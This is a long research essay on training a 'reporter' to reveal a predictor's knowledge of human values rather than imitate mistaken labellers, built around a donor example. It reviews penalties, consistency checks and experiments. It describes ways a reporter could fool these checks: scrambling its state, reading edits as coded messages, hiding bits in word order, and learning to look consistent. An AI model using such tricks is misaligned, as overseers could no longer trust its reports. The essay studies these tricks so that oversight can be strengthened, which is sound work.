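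Dana's labellers might only need to see the predicted rate at which she gives when she is alone. They can understand that figure without knowing how the predictor computed it, and would presumably change their answer to "an audience". This is easier for values than for diamonds, because a forecast of what someone does in private is the evidence the labellers lacked, whereas a forecast of camera footage can conceal a theft. The advantage shrinks when nobody can check the forecast. Dana's bank records confirm hers, but the nurse's can't be checked in the same way because the nurse has never been offered a job with no patients and no confrontations.

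Christiano and colleagues' counterexample depends on a predictor taking less compute to train when people don't have to understand how it works. People and their assistants improve their understanding by reasoning and experiment, and they have to understand each step. Gradient descent can improve a predictor without anyone understanding the steps. For example, it may take much less compute to train a network that predicts how a protein folds than one that can also explain to a biologist why it folds that way. If the same is true of predicting people's behaviour, the predictor will come to rely on regularities that even the best-taught labeller doesn't know. A reporter that imitates that labeller would match every label but miss those regularities.

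They therefore consider a more radical idea, *imitative generalisation*, which uses predictive accuracy to choose what people should believe. One first trains a model of how people would make predictions if they changed their beliefs in a given way. One then searches for the changes that would make those predictions most accurate. People adopt these changes and label the cases with their improved understanding.

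Suppose Dana's guests begin with the rule that fits her at dinners and apply it everywhere, so they always put her log-odds of giving at 1 + *N*. When she is alone and the need is great, they put her chance of giving at 0.88. The true chance is 0.27, so their average loss on these forecasts is 1.59 nats. The search would soon find the change "subtract 3 when nobody is watching", which reduces the loss to 0.58 nats, the lowest possible for choices that uncertain. The guests adopt the change and then label Dana correctly.

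But the search keeps whichever beliefs predict best, and those might replace need, audiences and generosity with 400 unnamed quantities. The guests could do the arithmetic and forecast every gift, but they couldn't say whether need or an audience matters more to Dana, because their new beliefs would include neither. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. In the vault, the improved beliefs may likewise contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

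They don't regard the mismatch as hopeless. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the program. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but we might need only a few years to find ourselves in it, and the match could be obvious once we had it. An obvious match is plausible for a diamond, which people can recognise by many independent signs, but less plausible for a word like "generous", since several groupings of the 400 quantities might fit it about equally well. Even guests who forecast perfectly would have to decide which parts of the machinery were Dana's wants and which were her errors. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that no forecast can settle that choice.

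After working through these proposals, Christiano and colleagues conclude that better labels are not enough in the worst case. They then consider penalising a reporter for how it computes its answers.

### Working back from what the labeller believed

A mistaken label can still be informative if we know what the labeller believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea for people who rate an AI's behaviour. Suppose a rater praises the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object. If we know she believed the grasp was real, we can conclude that she likes grasping rather than the appearance of it.

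They describe each event by a list of features. The rater assigns each feature a fixed value, and her rating is the sum of those values, each multiplied by how strongly she *believes* the feature is present. She really wants the same sum calculated with the true strengths instead of the believed ones. The method therefore solves for the values using her beliefs, then applies those values to the facts.

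In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories based on their rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The first story contains rule-breaking and a moral lesson, and she gives it −3. The second has non-linear storytelling instead of rule-breaking, and she gives it 1. The third has scariness instead, and she gives it 0. The fourth is very non-linear, with a strength of 3, and quite moral, with a strength of 2, and she gives it 4. These scores give four equations in four unknowns, and the only solution is that Alice values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1.

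Suppose an agent gives away money for Dana, and she rates its gifts. Let *n* be how much she values meeting a great need and *a* how much she values people hearing about it. She believes that the first gift met a great need and that everyone heard about it, and she rates it 4. This shows only that *n* + *a* = 4, so she could care mostly about need or mostly about credit. She believes that the second gift met a great need in secret, and she rates it 1. So *n* = 1 and *a* = 3. These values are right even if the charity had printed her name in its newsletter without her knowing, because her rating depends on what she believed. If we assume that she had read the newsletter, we have ratings of 4 and 1 for two gifts that look the same, and will probably put the difference down to noise.

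Inference fails when the rater never believes that a feature is present. Lang and Forré imagine someone who checks computer code, overlooks a security flaw in one program, and sees none in the others. Her ratings would be the same whatever she thought of security flaws, so they fit a scoring rule that rewards flaws just as well as one that punishes them. Adding a single program in which she does notice a flaw removes the ambiguity, even if she still overlooks the first one. Likewise, our reporter's labellers must sometimes recognise that somebody is giving for an audience. If they never do, correction cannot recover that motive from their labels.

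Lang and colleagues had earlier worked out the general condition for raters who see only part of what happens. Two accounts of what a rater wants are indistinguishable if the difference between them averages to the same constant under every belief she forms. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed the messages, so her ratings determine only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. An account on which she highly values successful installations with suppressed messages would fit her ratings, provided that it gave successful installations without suppression a low enough value to compensate.

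They tried the correction on four versions of such installation tasks, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of the four, while training that allowed for the raters' beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs of the rater causes only a small error in what we infer she wants. When there is ambiguity, the correction can backfire. In one of their constructed cases, some accounts of what the rater wants fit her ratings but would lead an agent to do worse than if it had simply tried to impress her.

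All of this requires knowing which features the labeller thinks in terms of and how strongly she believed each was present, and assuming that she turns those beliefs into ratings in a known way. We can't derive these assumptions from labels alone, for much the same reason that we can't separate a person's wants from her errors using only her behaviour.

Lang and Forré hope to relax the first two requirements by using the internal variables of a capable model instead of an explicit list of features. Their method needs only a larger set of features from which the labeller's own could be built by adding and subtracting. One copy of the model would process what really happened. A second would process what the labeller saw and represent it as she understood it, with the same blind spots. Researchers would fit the worths to her labels using the second copy, then transfer them to the first. To make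 the second copy think like a labeller, Lang and Forré suggest instructing it to do so, fine-tuning it, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call the idea that the copy would think this way the "most precarious assumption" in the proposal. A model can give the answers a person would give while its internal variables still track the truth, and the worths would then be fitted to the wrong features.

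When the labeller's only handicap is missing information, a simpler version uses the same model as the second copy, with its input cut down to what she saw. In the donor example, we would give the predictor only the evidence that the labellers had, and train the reporter on the predictor's resulting variables. That evidence includes private gifts for some donors and only dinners for others. The reporter would learn to answer "an audience" when the variables show that an audience matters, and "need" when they show only that a donor favours needy causes in company. When we later give the predictor Dana's full records, its variables for her will resemble those for donors whom labellers had seen in both settings, and the reporter should answer "an audience".

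This is close to what Armstrong's argument called for, keeping the labellers' standards but dropping their limited view. Even a human simulator might get Dana right if it had learned to say what a labeller would conclude from everything the predictor has seen. But it might instead have learned to work out which parts of Dana's life a labeller would normally see, and to answer from those alone. Both rules match every label, because during training the predictor never saw more than the labellers did. The method also assumes that the predictor infers no more from the dinners than the guests do. A very good predictor might pick up that Dana glances round the room before she bids, and it would then again have information the labellers lack.

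### Labels too poor to give the labeller away

Wentworth suggests in *Alignment By Default* that noisy labels could favour reading the predictor. Suppose a predictor already has a simple representation of human values, and we train a second system on labels that are related to those values but very noisy. The second system can score well by using the predictor's representation. To score better, it would have to model the process that produced the labels, and with luck the labels are too noisy for it to learn how. It would then use the predictor's representation of values as a proxy for our poor measure of them.

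The labels have to be good enough to point to values but not good enough to reveal how people made them. Wentworth says this range of label quality "may not even exist". He expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would show the difference.

We can estimate the window for the 1,000 donors using bit counts of the kind that Christiano invented for the two reporters. Suppose that the direct translator takes 1,000 bits to specify, the simulator takes 2,000, and a reporter that tosses a coin takes none. The translator overtakes the coin once it saves more than 1,000 bits in encoding the labels, and the simulator overtakes the translator once it saves more than a further 1,000. As before, one label in ten is predictably wrong. We can then add noise by reversing 40 per cent of all the labels at random.

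| Cost of specifying the simulator | Random noise | Labels for which the translator leads |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bits | none | about 1,900 to 2,100 |
| 2,000 bits | 40% reversed | about 54,000 to 95,000 |
| 1,500 bits | 40% reversed | no window |

Noise in the labels makes the window wider, even in proportion. But it slows the reporter in learning the person's values almost as much as in learning to imitate the labellers, so it can't create a window unless the simulator is considerably harder to specify than the translator. In this example, the simulator must be at least 56 per cent harder to specify, however noisy the labels are. Such a large difference is unlikely, because a predictor of people already contains a detailed model of its labellers. The noise also has to be unpredictable to the predictor, and a better predictor can predict more of it.

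Even if a window exists, somebody has to notice when training is inside it. Wentworth imagines people trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seem to do what they want. He expects the main failure to be deception, not necessarily deliberate, because this process selects for systems that look right. In Dana's case, the researchers would train several reporters on different noisy data sets and ask people who know her which one sounds best, and her dinner guests would choose the one that answers "need".

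Wentworth's 10 to 20 per cent chance of success assumes that predictors form a simple representation of values. Allowing for the possibility that they don't, he puts the overall chance at about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He still thinks the path deserves attention because, when it works, the system uses something close to real values rather than an approximation that could deteriorate as systems design their successors.

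### Rewarding explanations that predict

All the regimes so far try to repair the labels or the way training uses them. Researchers could instead stop scoring value reports against anyone's opinion and score them by how well they help to predict what a person does next. If a dinner guest's explanation of Dana, "she gives because the need is great", leads to a forecast that she will give as readily alone as at dinners, it will score badly because her private gifts will show that the forecast is wrong, however many guests agree with the explanation.

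Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a language model in roughly this way. They used data on people's choices between gambles, with 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing. In one problem, about 71 per cent of people chose a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $25 and a 10 per cent chance of $92 over a certain $27. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, first wrote out its reasoning about what people would do and then forecast the percentage who would choose each option. It wrote 12 such answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the 12. The score was mainly 1 minus the gap between the forecast and the true proportion, plus a small bonus for putting the reasoning first and the answer in the right format, and it did not depend on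 what the reasoning said.

The forecasts' mean squared error on the test problems fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148, about the same as for two versions of the model that Zhu and colleagues had trained to forecast without reasoning (0.0144 and 0.0155). The explanations mostly mentioned *expected value* (the average payout of a gamble) and people's dislike of risk.

To test whether the explanations affected the forecasts, the researchers swapped them between models. When the untrained model continued from the trained model's reasoning, its error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When the trained model continued from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695. Reasoning from the two models trained on forecasts alone did not help the untrained model. The explanations therefore carried information that affected the forecasts. That information may have included the answer itself, because the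 researchers removed only the final formatted figures before the swap, and one kind of step they had found in the reasoning was settling on a prediction.

Their control experiments are more informative about value reports, because they retrained the model on artificial choices whose real causes they knew. When the artificial choosers always took the option with the higher expected value, the model's explanations soon concentrated on expected value, but still occasionally mentioned dislike of risk, which had no effect on these choices. In another set, the choosers cared only about simplicity. If one option had a single possible outcome and the other had two, two-thirds of them took the first, whatever the sums of money. The model learned to forecast these choices almost perfectly, scoring nearly 0.97 out of 1. Among the causes its explanations mentioned, complexity rose from about sixteenth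 place to about sixth, still behind five causes that played no part in the choices.

Zhu and colleagues take the rise as evidence that explanations adapt to the data, and suggest that the other causes lingered because the instructions still described the task as predicting people. They may be right, but a reporter could have the same trouble with Dana. It could forecast her gifts almost perfectly while mostly describing the motives people usually attribute to donors, because a conventional explanation doesn't lower the reward if the forecast is right.

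The method also depends on what the model already knows. The researchers doubt that this kind of training would have led a model to discover prospect theory, an influential account of how people weigh gains and losses, if nobody had written about it before. With a smaller model of 2 billion parameters, the method did much worse than training on forecasts alone (an error of 0.0526 against 0.0162), and the explanations left out expected value. If a language model can offer only causes that people have already described, its explanations will miss the same causes that labellers miss, even though no labeller has graded them. The experiment also concerned the proportion of people who chose each gamble, which is a different task from explaining one person's choices, and it did not involve anyone's values in the same way as Dana's case.

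The explanation also need not reflect how the predictor makes its forecast. The model in the experiment produced both the explanation and the forecast, so it had no separate predictor to describe faithfully. A reporter attached to Dana's predictor could take the forecast of 27 per cent straight from *z* and write "because the need is great" next to it. To prevent this, we could give a second model only the reporter's words and reward the reporter for how well that model forecasts Dana's gifts. "Need" would then mislead the second model, and the reporter would lose its reward. But the reporter could still do very well by listing that she gives to 88 per cent of needy causes at dinners, 27 per cent at home, and so on. The list would be true and useful, and it would correct the guests' mistake, but it would not describe what she values.

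Testing explanations on a wider range of choices would partly help. "She loves applause" and "she is afraid of looking mean" lead to the same forecasts of Dana's behaviour at a dinner, but if she loves applause she will accept the next invitation, whereas if she is afraid she may find an excuse to stay at home. Rewarding accurate forecasts of both her behaviour at dinner and her response to invitations would favour the right explanation. It would not distinguish Dana from an anti-rational twin who hates applause and always acts against her wishes, because the twin would accept the same invitations.

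## Which penalties and consistency checks could tell the two reporters apart?

A reporter that imitates its labellers (the human simulator) and one that reads the predictor (the direct translator) can give the same answer to every training question. Friedl and colleagues showed that even perfect feedback on those answers cannot guarantee an honest reporter. Researchers therefore need another way to tell the two apart. They could add a *penalty*, which raises the training loss when a reporter works in some way that the human simulator should but the direct translator shouldn't. Or they could run a *consistency check*, which compares a reporter's answers with one another or with the predictor's behaviour, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

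### Penalising how a reporter works

Christiano and colleagues consider four penalties and find a counterexample to each. They assume perfect labels, so both reporters fit equally well and even a small penalty is enough to separate them. Some value labels are wrong, so a penalty would also have to outweigh the translator's losses on those cases.

The most obvious penalty is on complexity. A simulator has to contain everything labellers believe about how the world works, whereas a translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the translator gets longer as the predictor gets bigger, and the simulator doesn't. An example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Hypothetical observers see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and explain this in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. A translator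 must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If the objects are large enough, this takes more space than the observers' rough rules about how objects behave, and the penalty selects the simulator. If the predictor models people, the penalty may favour the simulator from the start, because the simulator can use a short pointer to the predictor's model of the labellers instead of storing their beliefs itself.

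A penalty on computing time is meant to favour the translator, on the assumption that the simulator must work through a labeller's whole chain of reasoning to answer a question, while the translator looks up something the predictor has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reasoning behind the training questions may be easy, and that in a predictor with 10 trillion variables, looking up a single human concept could mean consulting very many of them. They are more hopeful about this penalty than about the one on complexity, because somebody might devise questions that are slow for a simulator to answer but quick for a translator. But if the predictor has already forecast what the dinner guests will say about Dana, the simulator can look up that forecast too.

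Researchers could also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips. The predictor computes the theft before the rip, so a translator can answer early, while a simulator also needs the later variables that show whether the owner will see a clue. In the counterexample, the robber first tampers with the camera so that nobody could ever detect a theft, and then decides whether to steal. The predictor can then compute what the owner will believe before it computes whether the diamond was stolen, so the penalty favours the simulator.

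This penalty looks promising for value reports because Dana's motives come before her gifts, and her gifts come before anyone's opinion of them. But opinions can be settled early here too. Once the predictor has inferred that the labellers know a donor only from dinners, it has enough information to predict that they will say "need". A reporter can use that prediction without the predictor first inferring how the donor behaves at home.

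The last of the four penalties applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator, like a dictionary for one language, would produce nonsense if we attached it to another predictor, whereas a simulator needs only the parts that represent what labellers see, so it could work with many. But a simulator could contain a description of its own predictor and produce nonsense when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe. A simulator that uses the predictor's own model of the labellers depends on the details of that predictor anyway. Christiano and colleagues add that imitating humans captures the human part of a predictor just as well as translating does, so the translator's advantage has to come from the rest. A predictor trained only to forecast people contains very little besides the human part.

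The predictor's knowledge of people weakens all four penalties, so some proposals penalise the reporter for having that knowledge. The Alignment Research Center received several of these proposals, sometimes called mind-blindness, when it offered prizes for ideas about its problem. In one version, a second model predicts human behaviour from the reporter's internal state, and the reporter is penalised when the predictions are accurate. The Center's counterexample is a simulator that scrambles its internal state so thoroughly that no other model can use it.

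For value reports, mind-blindness would penalise honest reporters too. The fact that Dana gives more readily in company helps to forecast human behaviour, and it is exactly what we want a reporter to tell us. We could penalise only information that helps to forecast the labellers, but if donors label themselves or one another, the reports are about the labellers. Even with outside labellers, a translator needs a model of what they mean by "generous" to use the word, and that model helps to forecast what they will say. A translator doesn't need information about what the labellers have seen, such as who was at which dinner. Penalising only that information might help, although a simulator could scramble it too.

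### Cases that differ only in what a labeller could notice

Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical cases of tampering, only one of which people would notice. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people would notice it is probably a simulator.

We can do the same with two versions of Dana's file. She makes the same gifts in both, but in the second, one of the dinner guests keeps the charity's books and has told the others how little she gives in private. The predictor's weights for need and an audience are the same in both, so a translator will answer "an audience" each time. A simulator will answer "need" for the first file and "an audience" for the second. Dana must not know about the difference, because if she found out that the bookkeeper had been talking, she might start giving more at home, and an honest report might then change too.

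A reporter can pass this check by always imitating a typical guest who has seen only dinners, because it will then answer "need" for both files. We therefore also need pairs in which the motives differ but everything a labeller could notice stays the same, such as Dana and Omar at dinners. Some entrants for the Center's prizes proposed rewarding reporters whose answers differ within such pairs.

The Alignment Research Center replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that a program uses to make random-looking choices. The reporter works out how likely a labeller would think each possible explanation is, and lets the seed choose among them accordingly. Suppose careful guests think that 70 per cent of donors like these care most about need and 30 per cent about being seen. The reporter will answer "an audience" for about 30 per cent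 of donors, perhaps selected by the last digits of their account numbers. In 100 pairs like Dana and Omar, it will give the two donors different answers in about 42, and get only about 21 of those the right way round. A reward for variety would count all 42 as successes. If we have records of the donors' private gifts, we can see that the answers are unrelated to them.

Another proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the situation changes gradually. For example, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up too quickly to appear on video. The simulator reports nine thefts and then abruptly changes its answer, while the translator's answers hardly change. However, the penalty is unreliable if the predictor stores its knowledge in a form where small changes can greatly alter the meaning, as adding "not"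 to a sentence does. It could also punish an honest report about Dana. Her weight for need is 1, so if we gradually lower her weight for an audience from 3 to 0, the true answer to "Which matters more?" flips when the audience weight passes 1. It would be better to ask how much an audience multiplies her odds of giving, since that falls smoothly from about 20 to 1.

A related check on language models keeps the text the same and changes the model that reads it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a component that describes a model's internal state in words. Three models, each concealing a different word, read the same text. The descriptions named a word belonging to one of the other models at no more than 2.8 per cent of positions, so they were not just paraphrases of the text. But *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*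 (2025) found that on some tasks such a component provides no information beyond what it could get from the text alone. A value reporter needs the same comparison. We could train a second reporter only on what the labellers have seen, and check whether the first gives any correct answers that the second doesn't.

### The same person, different labellers

We could train one reporter on labels from dinner guests and another on labels from donors' accountants, then ask both about Dana. Translators should give the same answer, because they read the same variables. If the reporters are simulators, the first will answer "need" and the second will probably answer "an audience", because its labellers see all the gifts.

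When reporters trained by different labellers disagree, at least one is following its labellers, though perhaps only in its choice of words. For instance, an honest reporter trained by American labellers might call Dana vain, while one trained by Indian labellers might say she is under pressure, even if they agree about every gift. Asking how often she would give if nobody could find out avoids most of this ambiguity.

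Agreement among reporters is weaker evidence. The Center considered training many reporters and keeping those that agree with the rest. It objected that this helps only if some of them are translators, and that if training favours a particular kind of simulator, rewarding agreement will favour that kind most. Different groups of labellers can also share a mistake, as Latané and Darley's subjects and outsiders did about bystanders. Reporters trained on labels from those two groups would agree on the wrong answer.

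For the vault, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a faulty reporter will most likely say what a person would have said, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. The check stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from each other.

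No answer to a question about a person's values is alarming in itself. If we always believed the least flattering report, we would be right about Dana but would wrongly accuse Omar of showing off. We could instead treat any report that no labeller would have given as a reason to examine the predictor's forecasts about that person.

A single reporter can also learn from several kinds of labeller if we tell it which kind supplied each label. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then ask the trained model to satisfy a better evaluator than any it trained with. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. The reward it earned for approving wrong answers depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, and every evaluator in training was at least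 fairly suggestible. When the researchers described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with about 48 per cent for models trained with no descriptions or with shuffled ones. That average combines six training runs in which the model learned to follow the descriptions and three in which it did not.

For Dana, the descriptions would list what each labeller had seen. Changing the description while leaving Dana's file alone would show how much the reporter's answer depends on what its labellers know. We could then ask the reporter for the answer a labeller would give after seeing every gift. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar scheme, with a series of ever more careful evaluators, but objected that the reporter might learn how labels arise for each description in the training data and then behave badly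 on a description the data could never contain. "Has seen every gift" would be close to the training descriptions if some labellers had seen nearly all of a donor's gifts, but far from them if all the labellers knew their donors only from dinners.

### Changing what the predictor responds to

We can also compare a reporter's answers with the predictor's forecasts. We start with a case that has both a needy cause and an audience, then remove either one and see how far the forecast falls.

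| Situation | Dana's chance of giving | Omar's chance of giving |
|---|---|---|
| Great need, others watching | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Great need, alone | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Little need, others watching | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Removing the audience lowers Dana's chance far more than removing the need, so the report that need influences her more than the audience does is wrong. The same report about Omar passes this check, which doesn't require asking anyone what either of them values.

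But this check shows what the predictor's forecasts depend on, which may differ from what Dana's behaviour depends on. Suppose that whenever others were watching her, somebody also asked her directly for money, and that neither happened at home. Her records would fit equally well whether the weight of 3 belonged to the audience, to being asked, or partly to each. If we removed only the audience, the forecast might fall to 0.27, stay at 0.88 or end up in between, depending on how training divided the weight. To separate the two causes, a charity would have to choose at random which donors to ask in private and which to ask in front of others.

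Researchers can also edit variables inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers suspected that the model represented Texas before answering "Austin". They suppressed the feature for Texas and added one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have refuted their explanation if it had been wrong.

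For Dana, we would find the variable that the reporter reads and change it. If the variable is the predictor's weight for an audience, setting it to zero should lower the forecast for a needy cause at a dinner from 0.88 to 0.27, and the report should change to "need". If it is a variable for what the guests think of her, changing it should change the report but not the forecasts of her gifts. We could tell the two reporters apart this way even if they had never given different answers.

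This test may not work well on Dana, though. A woman who gives to be admired cares what the guests think of her, so the predictor may use their opinion to forecast her next gift. Editing that opinion would then change the forecasts too, and the simulator would look like a translator. We could reduce this problem by looking only at forecasts of gifts she expects the guests will never hear about.

One of the winning proposals for the Center's prizes would have used edits of this kind in training. Researchers would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give a different answer. They would then rerun the later parts of the predictor and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense together. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one small part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter imitates a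 labeller. If someone alters it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose Dana didn't care about an audience", and gives the answers a labeller would expect in that case. A small change is enough to encode such a message, so the researchers' search will find that change, and the reporter's other answers will all sound plausible.

This trick works because people judge the edit by the reporter's other answers. We can instead read the forecast of Dana's gifts directly from the predictor, and a coded message won't affect that forecast. To pass, the reporter must use a variable that does affect her gifts. It could still use that variable only when its value looks unnatural, and imitate labellers the rest of the time. We could guard against this by copying in values from real people. If we replace Dana's weight for an audience with Omar's, the number isn't unusual,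 and the report about her should still change. These safeguards follow from a set-up in which each motive has its own variable, which may not be true of a real predictor.

### Reports that help someone else to predict

We have already considered rewarding a reporter during training when its reports help a second model predict a person's choices. We can also test a finished reporter by checking whether its reports help the second model predict new choices.

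The test is easy to pass if the reporter can tailor its reports to each choice. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters for helping people to predict, and concluded that a simulator would do especially well. The simulator has access to the predicted outcome and describes a world that works as people expect, so people who reason from its description will forecast correctly. Suppose the predictor expects Dana to give at tonight's dinner and to refuse the same cause at home tomorrow. The reporter could tell a guest that Dana thinks the cause is desperate tonight but will have changed her mind by tomorrow. The guest, who believes need is what matters, would forecast both choices correctly. We should therefore finalize the report before we choose what the second model has to predict, and use the same report for many choices.

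A report might also identify Dana without describing her motives. "The woman at table four of the hospital gala" doesn't explain why she gives, but a second model with access to her file could use it to forecast her gifts perfectly. This is Šekrst and Geld's main objection to natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One component describes a language model's internal state in English, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards the first component when the second succeeds. Šekrst and Geld argue that success shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the state. The reward doesn't require the sentences to be true or even readable. They stay readable because the describing component first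 learns from summaries written by the language model Claude, and training then penalizes it for drifting from that style.

Several entrants for the Center's prizes suggested a similar test, in which a second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's state. The Center objected that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Ten adjectives can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. A reporter could describe Dana as selfless in ten adjectives and use their order to record both of her weights to two decimal places. Limiting the reporter to a few fixed answers would prevent this, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what Dana daydreamed about as a child. The Center considers this kind of code harder to rule out. Using a second model that had never trained alongside the reporter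 would help, because it would have had no chance to learn the code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by editing them. In Šekrst and Geld's account, a model was partway through a couplet, and the description of its state included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", rebuilt the state from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's actual state. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. We could similarly change "an audience moves her" to "need moves her" in a value report and see whether the predictor's forecasts change to match.

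A successful edit doesn't establish what the edited state represents. In another test, the researchers changed a description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and the model's choices changed too. They took this as evidence that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the choices would also have changed if the edited state were a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. Likewise, an edit that makes Dana's gifts depend less on an audience might be reducing either her love of applause or her fear of looking mean.

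Tests based on interventions and forecasts can confirm that something drives a person's behaviour, but not that the person endorses it. For example, the claim "He values the drug" would pass both kinds of test, even for an addict who hates being addicted.

### Learning to look consistent

If researchers use a check in training, the reporter learns to satisfy it. Christiano and colleagues call this the "look consistent game". They suspect there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They hope cheating might at least take more computation than answering honestly.

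Their most detailed check looks for strange correlations. We can adapt their vault example to donors. Suppose labellers believe that one donor in 100 is generous and that, independently, one in 100 feels guilty. They also believe that these donors, and no others, give at every dinner, so they expect about 20 in 1,000 to do so. In the predictor's model, having an audience leads 500 in 1,000 to do so. A simulator has to explain all 500 by generosity or guilt. It will label about 251 of them generous and 251 guilty, but only two or three both, because either explanation is enough by itself. If the two traits were independent, as the labellers believe, about 63 donors would have both. Nothing would lead a translator to produce this pattern, because it reads the traits from the predictor's own variables.

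A simulator could learn to pass this check by reporting both traits more often. To adjust the right correlations in the right direction, it would need information about where the labellers' expectations are wrong. In the vault example, getting this information might mean running an enormous predictor many times, which could make cheating slower than translating. Christiano and colleagues reply that a model only twice the size of the labellers' own might find their mistakes with little computation. With values, cheating is probably easier still, because a predictor of people should already be able to forecast what will surprise the labellers.

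Cheating is harder if the reporter can't predict which other cases the researchers will compare with the present one. Christiano and colleagues cite a computer science result that a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two provers that can't communicate than by questioning one. But comparing cases mainly catches reporters that invent a new explanation for each case. A reporter that explains everyone's behaviour with the same mistaken theory, such as that donors give in response to need, will still give consistent answers.

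Researchers could keep some checks out of training and use them only on the finished reporter. Training on labels alone doesn't reward a reporter for hiding its dependence on the labellers, so these checks are more likely to reveal it. This advantage shrinks if researchers keep retraining until a reporter passes, because the checks then influence which reporter is selected.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter is consistent. A translator might report both that an audience matters to Dana and that she gives less when alone, because it reads the same variable for both answers. A simulator would give both answers because labellers think they go together. A training process could favour the translator's kind of consistency if it could recognise it, but they admitted that they couldn't yet define a "reason" or say how a training process would use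 one. For this pair of answers, a rough substitute would be to edit the audience variable and check whether both answers change together, as a translator's should.

### Showing labellers the choices nobody has made

Dana's labellers can learn more from the predictor's forecasts than the owner of a vault can from forecast video, because the predictor can forecast what Dana would do alone, under a false name or with somebody else's money.

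Suppose we could show the labellers every such forecast, and call the complete set *b*. A simulator would then answer from *L*(*b*) instead of *L*(*o*). A translator could disagree with it only if the labellers had reasoned badly about *b*, or if the answer depended on something that affects none of the forecasts. In the second case, the answer can't be identified from behaviour, as when we ask whether Dana is her own anti-rational twin. People who think shared human judgment settles such questions would be content to leave them to the labellers, but realists would object that the predictor's internal structure might still contain the answer. This argument is based on the set-up, not on experiments, and it depends on the forecasts being right.

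Nobody could read all of *b*, since even 20 yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible situations. But a program could start from one situation and change each feature in turn, which takes 21 forecasts, and then change every pair, which takes another 190. It could then list the features that matter most, including some that labellers would never have asked about. It would have caught the effect of the stockings' position on the table if position was one of the features. It would miss any cause that the predictor tracks but nobody has thought to describe.

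Labellers may also misread good evidence. Strangers who saw all of a person's choices between homes still judged that person's weights less accurately than the person did. Summaries might help, since "an audience multiplies her odds of giving by 20" is harder to misread than a list of gifts. But whoever writes the summaries decides what to include, and a program rewarded for persuading the labellers could choose forecasts that supported a false report.

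The predictor may be wrong about choices nobody has made, because training only corrected its forecasts of choices people had made. If it forecasts that the nurse would accept the job with no patients and no confrontations, but she would in fact refuse, a perfect translator would give the wrong report, and labellers who saw the forecast would probably agree with that report. We could check a few such forecasts by making real offers, though not many for any one person.

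We could also ask the predictor about choices that bear on what people endorse. If it gives a 90 per cent chance that an addict would take a free pill to end his craving, we learn something about his endorsed values that we don't learn from his drug purchases. But it might give only a 20 per cent chance if someone offered him the pill during withdrawal, with the drug in front of him. Both forecasts could be accurate, and a labeller would still have to decide which one shows what the addict wants.

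## What have experiments with trained models shown?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a value reporter on a predictor of human behaviour and then tests it on people its labellers misjudge. Some related experiments test how well models predict people, and others test whether a model's reports follow its internal state when an easier answer is available.

### Predicting people

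Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is the best-known attempt at the kind of predictor Marks's plan needs. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur's average loss on the choices of participants left out of the training was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

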